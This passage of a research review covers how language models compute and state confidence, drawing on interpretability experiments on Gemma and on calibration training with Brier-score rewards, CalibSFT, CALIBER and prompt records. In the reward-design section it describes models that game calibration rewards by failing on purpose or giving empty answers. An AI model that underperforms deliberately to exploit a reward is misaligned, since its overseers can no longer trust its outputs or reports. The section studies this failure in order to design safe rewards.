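- The model works the number out only when someone asks, by looking back at the question and the answer.
- The number restates token probability, the signal that produced the answer in the first place.
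- The number reports a separate assessment of how well the answer fits the question.
- The number reports how ready the model is to stand by its answer, which need not match the chance that the answer is right.

The accounts can overlap, since a model could make a separate assessment but only when asked. Token probability is a weak candidate because the model's internal probabilities explained only about 2% of the variation in stated confidence across the 30 open-weight models described earlier. Choosing among the other accounts requires looking inside a model, which few groups have done. Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind led three of the five studies discussed here, and their internal measurements come mostly from Google's Gemma models.

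### Changing the activity after an answer

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each token it holds a long list of numbers, called its activity, which each layer updates using that token and the ones before it. Later tokens cannot change the activity at earlier ones. So if a model is asked for its confidence after it answers, and the activity just after the answer already shapes the confidence it will state, that part of the confidence formed before the request.

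The experiments in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* rely on this one-way flow. Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, was given a trivia question and its own earlier answer, followed by a line break, instructions to choose one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and a colon, where it gave its rating. The ratings were fairly informative, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71. The researchers intervened at the line break and at the colon, and used the token right after the line break as a control.

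One of their methods, steering, pushes the activity in a chosen direction. They averaged the activity for 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain", did the same for 25 rated "No chance", and took the difference:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{high}} - \bar{h}_{\text{low}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here h is the activity for a new question at one layer, h′ is the changed activity, and α sets the size of the change. All 50 answers were correct, so v could not simply be the difference between right and wrong answers. Adding v at the line break raised the stated confidence, and subtracting v lowered it. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the colon. There was no effect at the control token. The order of the layers suggests that the confidence forms at the line break and later layers carry it to the colon.

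Patching tests whether the activity at one position is enough to restore a rating. The researchers took answers with high confidence and replaced the answer's tokens with meaningless averages, which made the rating fall to the lowest phrase. They then put back the original activity at a single position and layer, and measured how much of the lost confidence c returned:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{damaged}}}{c_{\text{original}} - c_{\text{damaged}}}$$

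In layer 25, recovery was 24.3% at the line break and −1.4% at the control token. For an answer rated 0.85 before the damage and 0.05 after it, 24.3% recovery would raise the rating to only about 0.24. The line break therefore held some of the information behind the rating, but most of it probably travels by other routes or through several layers at once.

The activity at the line break might just record what the answer was. To check this, the researchers swapped the activity between questions. When an answer with a high confidence rating received the line-break activity of an answer with a low one, its rating fell, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between answers with similar ratings did not shift confidence in this way. The activity therefore carried something about confidence that was not tied to a particular answer. It could still be an input to the confidence estimate, such as how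 familiar the answer looks, rather than the estimate itself.

### How much happens before the request

The researchers conclude that the model does not work the number out on request. Their most direct evidence comes from blocking attention from one token position to another. Blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than blocking its attention to the control token. With a much shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, blocking attention from the colon to the line break changed about 21% of the ratings. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer changed about 20%, and the effect appeared in earlier layers.

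But in the original prompt, more than a hundred tokens of instructions separate the line break from the colon, and they can also attend to the answer. When the researchers blocked every later token from attending to the answer, 70% of the ratings changed. When they allowed only the line break to attend to it, 40% still changed. Almost none should have changed if the line break held all the information that mattered for the rating. Some of the computation therefore seems to happen at tokens that are part of the request. The researchers call the stored signal the dominant route rather than the only one.

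The prompt also began with a question and "an answer you previously provided", a hint that an evaluation was coming. Gemma was reading its answer back in a new prompt, not writing it. A model's activity depends only on the text so far, so this would make no difference if the text before the answer were the same, but the two prompts were different. The experiment shows that a signal forms when the model reads an answer, before it reaches the rating instructions. It is weaker evidence that the same happens when a user asks an ordinary question and never mentions confidence.

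Some of the signal can form even earlier. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, the same Gemma model answered multiple-choice questions, and its activity just before it answered explained 39% of the variance in its stated confidence. In the trivia experiment, the activity just before the answer explained only about 20%, and steering it had no effect. The difference is probably because a multiple-choice prompt lists the candidates, so the model can start comparing them before it picks one. At the end of the question, before the options appeared, Gemma's activity predicted almost nothing about its later confidence.

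### More than token probability

To find out what the signal contains, the researchers tried to predict Gemma's stated confidence in the trivia experiment from six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, including the average, the lowest and the first. The six summaries explained 10% of the variance, and adding the activity at the line break explained a further 38%. In a separate calculation in the same paper, this activity explained about 75% in total, so the exact share is uncertain. With either figure, it is unlikely that the stated confidence is just token probability in another form.

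The extra information did not make the stated number more accurate, though the researchers describe it as a richer evaluation of the answer. Average token probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than stated confidence did (AUROC 0.75 versus 0.71). The extra information helps explain why Gemma chose one phrase over another, but some of it may be bias, such as a tendency to rate an answer higher because it appears as the model's own.

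The main findings also held for ratings from 0 to 100, for maths and exam questions, and for Qwen2.5-7B. But in most of these experiments the model had to give its rating without reasoning, which is not how reasoning models normally work. The researchers also tested one reasoning model, Magistral Small, which wrote out its reasoning before it answered. As before, restoring the activity at the line break brought back much of the lost confidence, but blanking it out had no effect. Information about confidence had built up during the reasoning and peaked at the last reasoning token, so the model could probably get it from there. About 92% of Magistral's ratings were "Almost certain", which left little variation to study, and it still gave each rating without further reasoning.

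The prompts within each format also had fixed wording, so these experiments can't show whether a small change of wording affects the signal that forms after the answer or only how the model converts that signal into a number.

### Whether the model acts on its confidence

If stated confidence reports something the model uses, it should predict what the model does. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tests this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions and four models: GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The models first answered every question and rated their confidence. They were then given the questions again, with an option not to answer. In all four models, the earlier stated confidence helped predict which questions the model would skip, even after controlling for token probability. Token probability also helped predict skipping beyond what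 stated confidence did. Stated confidence was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers also steered Gemma's internal activity. It skipped 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% when they pushed hard towards low confidence and 7.0% when they pushed hard towards high confidence. This shift is less surprising given that they built the steering direction by comparing questions where the best answer was far more probable than the skip option with questions where the two were close. Adding that direction should reduce skipping almost by construction.

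In a further test, the models were told to withhold any answer they were less than a given percentage sure of. GPT-4o withheld more answers as the percentage rose, but it did not apply the cutoff literally. At a cutoff of about 46%, it was as likely to withhold an answer as to give it when its adjusted token probability was 80%. A user who writes "answer only if you are at least 80% sure" may therefore get a much stricter rule. Gemma hardly reacted to the same instruction until the cutoff passed 80%, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that made it withhold the most answers.

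### Commitment and correctness

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran tested whether stated confidence predicts this kind of decision better than it predicts whether the answer is right. In the first phase, a model answered a question and then, in a separate message, rated its confidence. Neither prompt mentioned withholding answers. In the second phase, the model saw the question and its answer again and chose whether to show the answer to a user or withhold it. Kumaran then calculated two AUROCs from the same ratings and subtracted one from the other:

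$$\text{gap} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{withheld}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}}$$

The table shows the results for ten-phrase ratings and token probability, with reasoning switched off. AUROC for correctness is the usual measure. AUROC for withholding is the chance that an answer the model kept had a higher rating than one it withheld. The SimpleQA questions here were multiple-choice, with four options.

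| Model and questions | Stated confidence: correct | Stated confidence: withheld | Token probability: correct | Token probability: withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, SimpleQA | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SimpleQA | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 235B, SimpleQA | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 27B, MMLU-Pro | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
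| Gemma 4 31B, MMLU-Pro | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3 235B, MMLU-Pro | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

In every row, stated confidence predicted whether the model would withhold an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Token probability predicted both about equally well in most rows. Ratings from 0 to 100 showed a pattern similar to stated confidence, except in two cases where they predicted neither outcome.

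The averages qualify the title's claim. Stated confidence predicted withholding with an average AUROC of 0.74, and token probability did almost as well, with 0.73. They differed much more in predicting correctness, where stated confidence averaged 0.59 and token probability about 0.70. Stated confidence predicts withholding better than correctness mainly because it is poor at finding errors, not because it is unusually good at predicting the model's decisions.

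### The thresholding objection

A gap can also appear when a model's stated confidence reflects only its chance of being right. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 100 at 50%, with exactly 90 and 50 of them right, and withholds every answer below 60%. Its confidence predicts withholding with an AUROC of 1, because the model used that number to decide what to withhold. The AUROC for correctness is only 0.74, because some answers at 90% are wrong and half of those at 50% are right. The gap is 0.26, as large as any in the table apart from Gemma 4's on SimpleQA.

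Kumaran raises this objection and tries to answer it by removing the part of stated confidence that token probability can explain. If c is the stated confidence and t the adjusted token probability, the remainder is

$$r = c - (a + bt)$$

where a and b give the best-fitting straight line for each model and set of questions. Token probability stands in for the evidence that the answer is right. If stated confidence were only a noisy report of that evidence, Kumaran argues, the remainder would be pure noise and would predict nothing. Instead, for the ten-phrase ratings, it predicted withholding with a median AUROC of 0.64 and correctness with a median of 0.49, which is no better than guessing.

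This rules out noise that arises only while the model writes its rating, because such noise would not affect a decision made in another message. A mistaken estimate of correctness could still be the cause. For example, a model that overestimates how likely answers with famous names are to be right will state high confidence in those answers and also choose to show them. Removing token probability would leave that bias in the remainder, which would then predict the decision but not correctness. A separate readiness to commit to an answer would produce the same pattern.

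In several cases, the remainder was slightly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Kumaran takes this as further evidence against a pure estimate of correctness, but subtracting a measure that tracks correctness well from one that barely tracks it can produce the same reversal by itself. Results also varied widely between models. On SimpleQA, the remainder kept about 90% of the power to predict withholding for Gemma 4 but only 17% for GPT-4o.

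The prompt format may strengthen the link between stated confidence and decision. Both prompts show the model its earlier answer and ask it to judge that answer, while token probability is measured when the model picks an option. The two requests may get matching responses just because they are similar.

Changing the consequences of an error would be a more direct test, because they should affect readiness to commit but not the chance of being right. Kumaran did something similar for the decision to answer or withhold, by removing the standard prompt's warning that some questions had no correct option and that it was better to be safe. The share of SimpleQA answers that GPT-4o withheld fell from 72% to 35%, and stated confidence still predicted withholding better than correctness. But the confidence ratings were collected before either version of the prompt was used, so the warning could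 not affect them. If a similar warning placed before the confidence request lowered the ratings, that would favour the readiness account.

Kumaran stops short of concluding that the number isn't confidence at all. A subjective, inaccurate estimate of correctness is still an estimate, and in most cases the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance.

### Reasoning models

The same gap appeared in four reasoning models: Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3 235B with reasoning on, Kimi K2 and GPT-oss-120B. Kumaran tested each on four sets of questions, including the very hard Humanity's Last Exam. In 15 of the 16 combinations, stated confidence was a better predictor of whether the model withheld its answer than of whether the answer was correct. The exception was Kimi K2 on Humanity's Last Exam. The median gap in AUROC was 0.16. For GPT-oss-120B on MMLU-Pro, the AUROC was 0.96 for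 withholding and 0.77 for correctness, so stated confidence was also a useful guide to errors.

The gap does not settle the thresholding objection here either, and the analysis meant to address it is weaker than before. Token probabilities were available for only two of the models, and by the end of a long chain of thought a model has usually settled on one answer, so its token probability is not very informative. On most of the multiple-choice questions, Kumaran therefore cut the reasoning off just before its end and forced the model to name an option. The resulting probability separated right answers from wrong ones less well than stated confidence did in four of the seven cases where both were available. Removing such a weak measure leaves much of the information about correctness in the remainder.

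The models also saw their full reasoning both when they rated their confidence and when they decided whether to show the answer. A chain of thought that ends in doubt could both lower the rating and lead the model to withhold the answer. Some results also depend on few decisions. On MMLU-Pro, the models withheld about 18 to 34 of their roughly 500 answers.

### Nearly perpendicular directions

Several of these studies look for directions in a model's activity, like the one used for steering. They compare two directions, u and w, by their cosine similarity:

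$$\cos(u,w) = \frac{u \cdot w}{\|u\|\,\|w\|}$$

Miao and Ungar looked for directions in the activations of the base version of Qwen2.5-7B that predicted its accuracy and its stated confidence. They measured accuracy by having the model answer each question 50 times, and measured stated confidence separately by asking it to rate its chances without answering. One direction predicted accuracy fairly well (an R² of 0.55 on new questions) and another predicted stated confidence very well (0.85). The cosine similarity between the two was below 0.04 in every layer, which means they were nearly perpendicular. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has good information about its accuracy but doesn't use it when it states a number.

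Perpendicular directions don't prove that two signals are unrelated. If many parts of the activity rise and fall together, two directions can pick out different parts and still give similar readings. The correlation between the readings is

$$\rho = \frac{u^\top \Sigma w}{\sqrt{(u^\top \Sigma u)(w^\top \Sigma w)}}$$

where Σ describes how the parts vary together, so a cosine of 0 means a correlation of 0 only in special cases. The method matters as well. The similarities described earlier, which ranged from 0.26 to −0.63 depending on the request, came from directions that Miao and Ungar defined as differences between averages, as in the steering experiments.

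Kumaran reports a similar result for Gemma 4 31B. From the model's activity just after the answer, before the second prompt, one classifier predicted whether the model would withhold the answer (AUROC 0.94) and another predicted whether the answer was right (0.66). The two classifiers' directions had a cosine similarity of −0.01. This low similarity is less striking given that Gemma 4 withheld 14.1% of its right answers and 16.9% of its wrong ones. Its decisions were almost unrelated to correctness, so there was little reason to expect the directions to align. The gap in AUROC is also less striking, because a model's activity should predict its own next decision more easily than a fact about the world that the model may not have learned.

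A steering test supports a causal link between stated confidence and the decision whether to answer. Kumaran took the direction for stated confidence in Gemma 4, removed the part it shared with the direction for token probability, and shifted the model's activity along the remainder. Shifting it towards low confidence made the model withhold more answers. Steering along the unshared part of the token-probability direction also changed the model's decisions, so both signals seem to matter. Kumaran did not run the test in Gemma 3, where the two directions were too similar to separate (cosine of about 0.80).

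### Circuits that push the number up

*Wired for Overconfidence* covers the last step, in which the model turns its activity into a number. The researchers used two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They replaced wrong answers with correct ones and kept the cases in which this made the model much less confident. They then traced which connections between the models' components made high numbers more likely than low ones.

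The top 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, reproduced at least 70% of the preference for high numbers, and removing them cut that preference by 74% to 79%. The most important components were in the middle and late layers and acted at the last token before the number. Within each model, many of the same components turned up for three different sets of factual questions.

In every case selected, the model gave its own wrong answer higher confidence than the correct one, so the circuit may account for that preference rather than overconfidence in general. However, changing the ten most important components also improved calibration on a full set of questions. For Qwen, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.492 to 0.111 and the Brier score from 0.430 to 0.130.

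For Llama, one version of the change cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.570 to 0.018, with a Brier score of 0.161. A model that was right 20% of the time and always stated 20% confidence would score about the same, so lowering the stated confidence alone could produce a result like Llama's.

### How the results fit together

The studies are consistent about where the signals occur. In Gemma 3, confidence information appeared after the answer and reached the final token in later layers. The circuit in the smaller models acts at the final token, so it could inflate a signal that formed earlier. No study has traced both stages in one model.

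Miao and Ungar had models rate their chances on a question without answering it, so the number had to come from the question and the request for a rating. A model may therefore retrieve an earlier assessment when someone asks about a finished answer, but work out a new estimate when someone asks whether it could answer.

The studies agree less on how much stated confidence depends on the answer. When the researchers replaced Gemma 3's answers with averages, its stated confidence fell to the lowest phrase. When Seo and colleagues replaced answers with filler tokens in other models, confidence stayed high. Either the difference in models or the difference in how the answers were replaced could explain the different results.

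Kumaran's papers are also in some tension with each other. One describes stated confidence as a sophisticated evaluation of the answer, and the other describes it as a sign of commitment that is only loosely tied to correctness. Both descriptions can hold if the model assesses its answer badly and then uses that assessment for both its stated number and its decision. This reading doesn't require a separate readiness signal, though it doesn't rule one out.

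The explanations call for different fixes. If a model has good information about its accuracy but doesn't use it, connecting that information to the stated number is enough. Miao and Ungar did this by estimating accuracy from the model's internal activity and steering the stated confidence to match. They report that this improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. If the model's assessment is itself wrong, connecting it to the number more closely won't help, and the model has to learn to judge its answers differently.

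## Training a model to state its confidence

A prompt can only bring out behaviour that a model has already learned, while training can add new behaviour. Comparing the two shows how much of a model's miscalibration better wording could fix. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on labelled examples in 2022, but most recent work uses reinforcement learning. In this method, the model answers a question several times, a program scores each reply, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The effect on stated confidence depends on the scoring criteria.

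### Rewards that ignore or inflate confidence

Reasoning models usually train on a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with a 70% chance of being right then earns 0.7 on average whether it states a confidence of 5%, 70% or 100%, so the reward doesn't favor the accurate number. The reward does favor guessing, since even a 10% chance of being right earns more on average than "I don't know".

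Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions about supplied paragraphs. The model's accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. When the researchers asked for its confidence after training, it wrote a number close to 100% almost every time. Its ECE was 0.37, equal to its error rate, and its AUROC was 0.50.

Preference training can raise a model's stated confidence. It uses a reward model, which learns from human choices between replies to score new ones. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, attached a random high or low confidence rating to the same reply and found that reward models consistently scored the high-confidence version higher, even when the reply was bad. Chat models also stated higher confidence after preference training than before it, and their calibration got worse although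 their accuracy generally improved. The researchers then retrained a reward model to give bad replies higher scores when they stated low confidence. With this reward model, Llama 3 8B's ECE on school maths was 6.4 percentage points lower than with ordinary preference training.

When confidence is expressed in words, reward models seem to penalise doubt more than they favour emphasis. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model's scores averaged 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for statements that stressed certainty and −1.86 for hedged ones. The evidence on numerical confidence is also more mixed than Leng's results suggest. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a survey, cites earlier work in which stated numbers became better calibrated after preference training.

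### Paying for honest numbers

Damani and colleagues added a penalty for inaccurate confidence. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

The penalty is the Brier score of a single answer. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - \bigl[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

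The last term disappears only when q equals p, so the average reward is highest when the model states its actual chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, the average penalty is 0.21 for writing 70% and about 0.27 for writing 95%. A model that states p gets an average reward of p², which increases with p, so giving the answer most likely to be right also raises its reward.

Without the reward for correctness, a model could get the highest reward by giving an empty answer with 0% confidence, since that answer is certain to be wrong and so has a perfect Brier score. Damani and colleagues tried this calibration-only reward on a model that had already learned to answer the questions, and the model ended up giving empty or trivial answers. Its accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) were both 0.

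The weight of the penalty relative to the reward for correctness also matters. If the penalty counts double, a model that honestly states its chance p of being right earns 2p² − p on average, which is negative when p is below 50%. The model would then do better to fail on purpose and earn exactly zero. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the Brier penalty is safe only if it counts no more than correctness does. The paper also reports that models trained with unsafe rewards learned to fail selectively on ordinary sets of questions.

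A logarithmic penalty has the same weakness, because it grows without limit as the model's confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%. Combined with a reward of 1 for a right answer, it makes failing on purpose the better choice when the chance of being right is below about 65%. Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game in which the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution and predicted the next one. With the logarithmic penalty, the model gave up on nearly every round. With the Brier penalty, it was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, however, the model trained with the logarithmic penalty kept answering and did only slightly worse than the Brier version, so the incentive doesn't always lead a model to fail on purpose.

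### Training against prompting

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one or both key paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The calibration-trained model wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before giving its confidence number. To separate the effect of training from that of the prompt, they also asked the correctness-trained model for such an analysis and told the calibration-trained model to skip it.

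| Training and prompt | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Brier score, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, six new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, with analysis | 62.3% | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Calibration reward, no analysis | 61.7% | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Calibration reward, with analysis | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

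Asking for an analysis lowered ECE on HotpotQA by 0.03, while the new reward lowered it by 0.28 even without an analysis. Accuracy hardly changed. The reward also raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69. This is stronger evidence that training achieves something a prompt does not, because several prompts described earlier cut ECE just by lowering the stated confidence. The gain in ranking is modest, however. A model that wrote 62% beside every answer would have a Brier score of about 0.235, not far above the trained model's 0.21.

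The averages for new tasks hide large differences between them:

| Task | Accuracy | ECE, correctness reward | ECE, calibration reward | AUROC, calibration reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (hard facts) | 12% | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 42% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 | 45% | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| TriviaQA | 61% | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
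| CommonsenseQA | 91% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.73 |

*(Accuracy is that of the model trained with the calibration reward.)*

Calibration was worst on the hardest and easiest tests. The scores suggest that average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA, where the model was right 12% of the time, and about 61% on CommonsenseQA, where it was right 91% of the time. So the model had learned to write moderate numbers but did not adjust them enough to the difficulty of a new task. The correctness-trained model looks better calibrated on CommonsenseQA only because it always states confidence near 100%, which is about right on an easy test. Its AUROC there was 0.50, meaning its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

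Training on maths gave similar results, with an ECE of 0.10 on maths and 0.25 on new tasks. A variant that first imitated 500 sample analyses was better calibrated, but its accuracy on new tasks was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without that step. This variant often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding one line to the prompt to warn against this raised its accuracy to 49.8%.

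### Numbers the model never tries

Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that a model writes. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten replies per maths question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B before any confidence training. Fewer than 5% of the stated values were below 0.5, and wrong answers had high values too.

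Wang and colleagues show why such a habit is hard to break. Suppose the model writes the i-th possible number with probability π_i, that this number earns u_i on average, and that the average over all the numbers is J. Training then adjusts the model's preference for that number in proportion to

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of getting a question right. If it states 95% confidence in 98 replies out of 100 and 30% in the other two, training pushes it towards the accurate 30% about thirteen times more weakly than if it stated the two numbers equally often.

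After training with Damani's reward, Qwen3-8B still gave the same few confidence values most of the time. On one set of maths problems its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. AUROC was also reported not to rise during training, which is hard to reconcile with the final results, where it averages 0.72 on maths before training and 0.82 after. Relying on a few values seems to limit the improvement without preventing it.

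Their remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model on examples before reinforcement learning starts. The model answers each question 50 times, and each reply gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the reply's own score, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 replies are right, the target is 80% for a right reply and 30% for a wrong one. The researchers pick equal numbers of examples for every target value, so that the model practises stating low confidence as often as high. The model learns to state its confidence from all the replies but learns reasoning only from the right ones.

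| Qwen3-8B | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, new tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| Damani's reward only | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then Damani's reward | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

CalibSFT also improved all four of the other reinforcement learning methods tested. But when used alone, it made the ranking worse on new tasks, so reinforcement learning was still necessary. The results fit the explanation about untried numbers, but CalibSFT also teaches the model its own success rates, which might help even a model that already used the whole scale.

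The starting model may explain why Damani and colleagues saw less clustering. Their main experiment began with a base model, which used the full range of confidence after training. When they started from Qwen3-8B or OLMo 2 7B Instruct instead, AUROC on HotpotQA reached only 0.58. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found clustering after calibration training on programming tasks and argues that no redesign of the reward can remove it, because the model still has to generate its confidence as text. CalibSFT keeps the reward the same and changes how the model states confidence at the start. Its success suggests that stated confidence can still be improved.

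### Separate targets before and after reasoning

In CALIBER, a method by Finlay and colleagues, the model writes one confidence number before reasoning and another after answering. The two are different probabilities, so they are trained on different targets. The target for the first is the share of the model's attempts at that question that succeed, and the target for the second is 1 if that particular answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

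Training both numbers from the start failed because the early numbers soon collapsed to a handful of values. All the attempts at a question share the same early target, so if the model writes similar early numbers each time, the rewards for them barely differ and give it little to learn from. Training the early number alone first solved this. That stage took 400 of the 500 steps with a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 steps with a 30-billion-parameter one.

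The table compares the later number with a version of Damani's method trained on the same maths problems, and with a version of CALIBER with the two targets swapped. All figures are ECE.

| Model and test | Damani's reward | Swapped targets | CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, maths | 0.092 | 0.024 | 0.028 |
| 7B, GPQA | 0.149 | 0.123 | 0.093 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 0.161 | 0.128 | 0.082 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 0.546 | 0.529 | 0.296 |
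| 30B, maths | 0.029 | 0.087 | 0.022 |
| 30B, GPQA | 0.130 | 0.143 | 0.025 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 0.144 | 0.256 | 0.111 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 0.437 | 0.536 | 0.399 |

On the maths problems, the smaller model did about as well with the targets swapped, so those results don't support matching each number to its own target. The results on the new tasks do support it, since CALIBER had a lower ECE than the swapped version on all three at both sizes. The larger models are harder to compare because Finlay and colleagues describe one schedule for the swapped version, with 400 steps of preparation and 100 of full training, whereas the larger CALIBER model had 100 and 400. They also used the maths test to choose which saved copy of each model to report, which probably inflates all the maths scores.

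One comparison method asked the model only for a number, before any reasoning. With the 30-billion-parameter model, this gave an excellent ECE of 0.023 on maths, but an AUROC of 0.508, where 0.5 is chance. The model had in effect learned its average success rate and wrote something close to it every time.

All these methods train a model to state its confidence in a single answer. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that earlier calibration rewards do not train a model to predict whether it will eventually succeed at a long task.

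### A planned experiment that failed

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes an approach that needs less compute, training a model on examples without reinforcement learning. Its author, Jon-Paul Cacioli, registered the plan and success criteria before collecting evaluation data. Gemma 3 4B answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set a confidence target between 5% and 95%. Cacioli then trained the model on its most common answer to each question and the corresponding target. Despite the term "self-consistency" in the title, the target depends on how many answers were correct, not how many matched, so the method needs an answer key.

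The plan was to train only on questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model false answers. That left 1,107 questions, most with a target confidence of 95%. The model could fit them by writing 95% every time, and it mostly did. On new trivia questions, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. These results met the registered criteria for stopping.

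In a step outside the plan, Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774. When he shuffled the targets among the questions, it was only 0.501, so practice with the format can't explain the gain. But the model now almost always wrote 5% or 95%, probably because it had been either always right or always wrong on 85% of the training questions. It was right on 77.1% of the answers it marked 95% and 22.3% of those it marked 5%.

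The rescued model's accuracy was 49.7%, almost the same as the failed version's. Since the failed version never trained on wrong answers, training on them can't be the main reason for the lost accuracy. The result comes from one model and one training run, and Cacioli treats it as exploratory. It shows most clearly that the original plan went wrong because the model saw no examples of low confidence and so had no chance to learn when to write a low number. Wang and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning.

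### Past attempts in the prompt

Developers can also show a model its track record without retraining it. In *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a model first answers 50 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and states its confidence in each answer. Under the scoring rule, an answer given at 90% confidence earns 55 points if it is right and loses 87 if it is wrong. The prompt for each new question then begins with a round-by-round record of the answers, confidence and scores, including a label such as "OVERCONFIDENT", and ends with a request to think step by step.

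The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, o3-mini, Gemma 3 27B and gpt-oss-20B on exam questions, trivia and school maths. The table gives the averages.

| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.641 |
| With the record | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.658 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.692 |
| With both | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.677 |

Most of the improvement comes from the reasoning, which raised accuracy by 14 points, closer to the models' high confidence. The record lowered ECE by 0.03 without reasoning and by 0.04 with it. With reasoning, the record also slightly worsened the ranking.

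The models probably don't work out the best strategy for the scoring game. Fang and colleagues also tried a rule that adds or subtracts the same number of points depending on whether the answer is right, and describe it as rewarding honesty. It doesn't. If c is the stated confidence, p the chance of being right and k the number of options, the average score is

$$(2p - 1)\left(c - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)$$

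This is linear in c, so the best choice is the highest allowed number when p is above 50% and the lowest when p is below 50%. Yet records scored this way worked almost as well, with an average ECE only 0.011 higher. Ten rounds also worked about as well as fifty. The model may benefit only from learning that it has been overconfident, which a single sentence could convey, but none of the three sets of comparisons tests that.

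The record had an effect of about 0.03, the same as asking Damani's correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty. The match may be a coincidence, since the models and questions differ, but both prompts left most of the miscalibration in place. A record is still more practical for someone who can't retrain a model. It needs only a few dozen questions with known answers, and they don't have to come from the user's own subject.

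## How well current models' numbers hold up

Most of the training experiments used small open-weight models. Companies rarely publish calibration scores for their large commercial models, so the evidence on those comes mainly from outside researchers. Their 2026 results differed widely, sometimes for the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, was almost perfectly calibrated on average in one test and overconfident by about 51 percentage points in another. Much of the disagreement comes from how hard the questions were and how the researchers chose them.

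### Hard and easy questions

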